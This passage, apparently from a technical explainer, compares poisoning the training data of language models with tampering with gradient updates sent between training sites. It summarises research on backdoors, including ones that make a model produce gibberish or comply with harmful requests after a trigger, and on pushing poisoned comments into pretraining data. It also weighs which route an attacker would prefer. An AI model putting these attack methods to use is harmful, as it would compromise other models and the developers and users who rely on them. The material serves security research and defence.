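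| Message altered during these steps | The spike disappears unless the attacker interferes again | The machines' results match, but a received message differs from the one sent |
| Message altered before the checkpoint | The spike may return | Starting from an earlier checkpoint removes it |

When Google trained Gemini 2.5, its system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip to find the source of an error. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption. In 100,000 steps, that would be 250 repeats and 15 real faults. Most suspicious steps therefore had some other explanation, and an operator who treated each one as an attack would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

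A chip with a permanent fault might make the same mistake twice, so it helps to repeat the calculation on other hardware. Meta's system has the GPUs in a server check one another and removes the server if one GPU's result differs from all the others. It also distinguishes errors on a chip from differences that arise in communication, which can be benign because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding.

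Replaying training from a checkpoint does not always settle the question. Near step 199,555 of the 375B model's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The developers resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked again almost immediately. Going back to step 196,000 got training past this point, but more spikes followed. The developers then resumed more than forty times from step 200,500 before another deeper rollback worked.

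Unstable weights or optimizer averages probably caused this, and nothing suggests tampering. But an update altered between steps 196,000 and 199,500 could have produced the same pattern, because the checkpoint would have preserved its effects. To rule that out, a developer would need trustworthy records of the messages sent before the checkpoint.

If the messages sent and received don't match, the developer can move the traffic to another route. If the mismatches stop, the problem was probably on the old route, but the cause is still unknown. A network device with faulty memory could corrupt a message and then calculate a valid error-checking code for it, just as an attacker could. Applying the difference between the two messages to a copy of the model might help identify the cause. A difference that adds a consistent behavior would be hard to blame on faulty memory, but one that only makes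 the model slightly worse could come from faulty memory or an attacker.

Operators therefore need to save the evidence before they restart. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a logbook in which engineers could look up earlier failures and their fixes. An entry that recorded only a loss spike and a successful restart would be of little use in a later investigation. If it also included hashes of the messages, the results of any replay, and the machines and links involved, a developer could later look for a pattern.

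## How does tampering in transit compare with poisoning the data?

For most attackers, poisoning the training data would be easier than altering messages between sites. It requires no break-in, and the attacker doesn't need the model's weights because the developer's own machines compute the gradients from the poisoned text. Tampering in transit could still appeal to an attacker who already has network access, particularly if the developer controls its data closely or training is nearly over.

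In principle, false gradients can do anything to a model that poisoned data can. An attacker who can send any gradient can send the one that the poisoned data would have produced, as long as they have the weights needed to calculate it. It is harder to say whether poisoned data can do everything that false gradients can, and the answer differs between simple models and neural networks.

### When the two attacks are equivalent

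Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that poisoning the data and tampering with the updates are equally powerful in one kind of federated learning. The proof implies that someone who only contributes data can do as much harm as a "Byzantine" participant, who may send anything at all. This matters because critics had called the Byzantine threat unrealistic when the participants are mostly trusted machines.

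In the system they studied, each user trains a personal model on their own data, and a shared model ties the personal ones together. The proof requires four conditions:

- The loss is convex, which roughly means that it is shaped like a single bowl, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck.
- Any user who supplies enough honest data ends up with the personal model they wanted, whatever data the others supply.
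- The learning rate stays constant.
- The attacker's gradients settle toward a fixed value.

If a gradient attack can bring the shared model to a given target, some poisoned dataset can also bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes.

The construction works backward from the gradient to a model, and from the model to data. Suppose the model has one parameter and each user sends the gradient 2 × (shared value − personal value). The shared value stops moving when the gradients add up to zero. Two honest users have so much data that their personal values stay at 1, and the attacker wants the shared value to be 5. At 5, each honest user sends 2 × (5 − 1) = 8, so the attacker must send −16 to keep it there. An honest user would send −16 if their personal value were 13, because 2 × (5 − 13) = −16. The attacker therefore needs data that would train a personal model to the value 13.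 If the model multiplies its input by the parameter, the attacker can use examples such as an input of 1 with the answer 13, or an input of 2 with the answer 26.

The theorem guarantees that such a dataset exists, but it may be large or look odd. In linear regression, a single example is enough, but its values grow with the number of users, so a simple outlier check could catch it. Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested the idea on handwritten digits. Ten honest users held 60,000 images between them, and the attacker added 2,000. The shared model learned to label every digit as the next one up. Some of the attacker's images had pixel values impossible in a real image. A version with valid pixels worked equally well but needed much more data.

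The proof does not cover deep networks because they do not meet the second condition. Swapping neurons gives different weights that compute the same function, so the data cannot determine a single set of weights. Farhadkhani and colleagues could apply the theory only to the last layer of a network whose other layers are fixed.

The theorem also covers only attackers who keep sending false gradients. If the loss has a single minimum, one altered message has no lasting effect, because training ends in the same place wherever it starts. Training a neural network can end in many different places, so the effect of one altered message might last.

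### The advantage of reacting to what others send

The proof assumes that the server simply adds up the users' gradients. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) found that the equivalence can fail when the server uses a robust rule that discards suspicious updates. They measured how much the finished model could change if one honest training example were different. A model that is very sensitive to single examples may do worse on new data than on its training data.

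If f of n workers are corrupt, the extra sensitivity from poisoned data is proportional to f/(n − f). With arbitrary updates, it can grow at least as fast as √(f/(n − 2f)) once a third of the workers are corrupt. Ignoring constant factors, these formulas give 0.5 for poisoning and 1 for arbitrary updates when 5 of 15 workers are corrupt, and about 0.9 and 2.6 when 7 are. In a numerical test with 15 workers, arbitrary updates did more harm than the worst possible poisoning for every number of corrupt workers from 1 to 7.

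The two attacks differ because a poisoner must commit to a dataset before training starts, and each gradient must still come from real examples. Someone who controls the messages can watch the honest workers and change tactics during training.

The gap may matter less in pretraining, because large runs mostly use new text. Boudou and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that the two threats are comparable when honest workers draw new examples at every step. Their own proof also assumes convex losses and a corrupt minority, so it doesn't cover a run with two sites, one of them compromised.

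### Neural networks are harder to ruin through data

In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) extended the idea to neural networks by reversing the privacy attack in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. They started with a malicious gradient instead of an intercepted one and searched for images that would produce a gradient close to it.

In the privacy attack, a real example produced the gradient, so a matching input must exist, but a malicious gradient may not match any input. Each image had only 3,072 numbers to adjust, far fewer than a typical network has parameters, so images can produce only some of the gradients that an attacker could send directly.

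The method still worked in one setting, where Bouaziz and colleagues trained image classifiers with plain gradient descent and ordinary averaging, and poisoned images made up 1% of every batch. Three of the four runs diverged, which left the model no better than guessing. The researchers describe this as the first time data poisoning alone had made a neural network useless.

The same attack failed when the model was trained with Adam. With 20% of each batch poisoned, the model's best accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 62.1%, although reaching it took 22 passes through the data instead of 4. When the researchers sent the false gradients directly, accuracy dropped to about 10%, the level of chance, with either optimizer and only 1% contamination. Language model developers usually use Adam, so this gap between poisoning data and sending false gradients is more relevant to them than the attack's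 success with plain gradient descent.

The setting was also a worst case because the attacker knew the current weights and made new poison at every step. Someone who posts text on the web can do neither. Text would also be harder to poison this way, since an attacker can adjust a pixel by a tiny amount but not a word.

Neither study answers this question for lasting backdoors in language models. In principle, the attacker's target in the 2022 theorem could be a backdoored model, but the theorem covers only convex losses. Bouaziz and colleagues used neural networks but tried only to ruin or slow their training. In both studies, the attacker contributed its own data or gradients and did not alter anyone else's.

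### A few hundred documents

Experiments with language models show that surprisingly few poisoned documents are needed to plant a simple backdoor. Souly and colleagues ran the largest set of pretraining experiments on poisoning up to that time. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions.

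The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200, and an increase of 50 was enough to garble the text noticeably. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

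If the required number of poisoned documents is roughly constant, large models become easier targets, because more training data gives an attacker more places to insert the same few documents. Attackers had previously seemed to need a fixed share of the data, which would have made large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues also found that the required number stayed roughly constant in fine-tuning. When they taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the result.

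This differs from federated averaging, where each additional honest participant dilutes a malicious update. Two possible reasons are that clean text has little effect on rare triggers and that larger models learn more from each example.

Other backdoors may need more than 250 poisoned documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than frontier models. More complex behavior seems to need more poisoned documents, since the command-running backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted rarely worked with 2,500. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive post-training.

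### Getting poisoned text into the training set

The experiments placed the poison directly in the training data. A real attacker would have to publish it and hope that the developer collected and kept it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds of that for comments posted on ordinary web pages. They replaced existing comments in saved pages with their own text, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the pages through the filters used for an open training dataset.

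About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those ended up in documents that passed the filters. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13% of pages would yield a poisoned document, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

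The comparison with the study by Souly and colleagues is loose, however, because the inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the study's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. No one has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect.

Some developers also have language models rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the kind of gibberish used for the 250-document backdoor but preserved about two thirds of false claims. Rewriting would therefore hinder an attacker who relies on gibberish more than one who wants to spread a plausible falsehood.

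Poisoned data that gets through may still have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favored one of two rival companies and contained no trigger. When these comments made up 0.1% of the training tokens, their 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of the main result in Hu and colleagues' study of backdoors. The two studies measured different things, and SFT may correct a general preference more easily than a behavior tied to a trigger.

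### Compromised software can make poison stronger

Attackers can tamper with both the data and the training process, as Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did in *(A)iSpy*. They assumed that a developer had installed a malicious add-on for the training software, and that an accomplice had put a single poisoned image in the training data. The add-on recognized the image and amplified its effect on the model.

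The researchers tested this on three image datasets, with two kinds of trigger for each. Poisoning one image gave an attack success rate of 0.1% to 3.2% without the add-on and 92% to 98% with it. Two tools for finding poisoned data worked well when 2.5% of the images were poisoned but missed the poisoned image when there was only one.

This attacker had more access than someone on a network link, because the add-on could read individual training examples, not just a whole site's total gradient. Authenticating messages wouldn't have helped, because the compromised machine would have signed its own bad updates. The study shows that a nearly clean dataset is weak evidence of a clean model if other parts of the process are not secure. No known experiment has combined poisoned data with tampering in transit.

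### The routes side by side

The table compares data poisoning with the two kinds of attack on updates.

| | Poisoning the data | Controlling a site | Altering messages in transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Publishing text that the developer collects | A site's training machines | An unprotected link, stolen keys or a compromised network device |
| Knowledge | Little, and no weights | The attacker has the weights and code | Little for general damage; recent weights and the message layout for a backdoor in a language model |
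| Precision | Depends on what the model learns from the text | High, since the attacker can test a change first | High in principle with DiLoCo, but Adam distorts changes to per-step gradients |
| Persistence | The model can keep relearning the behavior | The attacker can renew the backdoor | Unknown over a full run; fades unless the attacker renews it |
| Traces | Documents in the training set | An unusual update with a valid signature | A received message that differs from the one sent |
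| Main defenses | Filtering, rewriting and checking where text came from | Recomputing the site's work and comparing updates | Authenticating messages and recomputing the aggregate |

Tests of the finished model apply to all three routes, but they are unlikely to find a backdoor whose trigger the tester doesn't know.

A defense against tampering in transit may not stop data poisoning. Boudou and colleagues suggest that participants use cryptographic proofs to show that each update came from a dataset they had committed to. Such a proof would expose a false update, but a gradient computed correctly from poisoned data would pass.

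### Which route would an attacker choose?

The case for poisoning is strong. An outsider can try it remotely with few resources and loses little if it fails, while a well-run link between data centers authenticates its traffic. Poisoned data can also be spread through the whole run, so the model keeps training on it, while a backdoor from one altered message starts to fade immediately. On this view, anyone able to break into a data center's network would have little reason to use that access for something as difficult as editing gradients.

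In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' federated test, an attacker who controlled updates needed far fewer participants than one who poisoned data. That efficiency is a weaker argument for tampering in transit than it seems, because planting many documents on the web may be easier than compromising a single network device.

Tampering in transit becomes more useful relative to poisoning when the developer controls the data. Outsiders have fewer chances to poison the data of a company that trains on licensed, filtered and rewritten text, and post-training data is usually private. But the sites still exchange updates computed from that data, so an attacker on an unprotected link could bypass the curation. This matters most for a developer that trains in several places on data that no outsider can influence.

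Tampering also gives the attacker more control over timing. A poisoner has to publish the text before the developer collects it, perhaps months before training, and can't choose when the model will be trained on it. An attacker on the link can wait until late in the run, when a change is more likely to last. Many developers end pretraining with a smaller, higher-quality dataset, which would be harder to poison from the web. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how that phase affects a backdoor planted earlier.

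An attacker might also care about who else is affected. Poisoned web pages can end up in several companies' training sets, and any of those companies might find and publicize the pages. An altered message affects one training run and leaves nothing in the training data. Unless the developer kept hashes or copies of its messages, the only record of the change may be in the weights.

These advantages depend on the link being open to attack, and an attacker who compromised a training machine would gain most of them with less difficulty. Tampering in transit is therefore most plausible for an attacker who can reach a network device but neither the data nor the machines at either end. End-to-end authentication would prevent it, with much less work than screening trillions of tokens for a few hundred poisoned documents.
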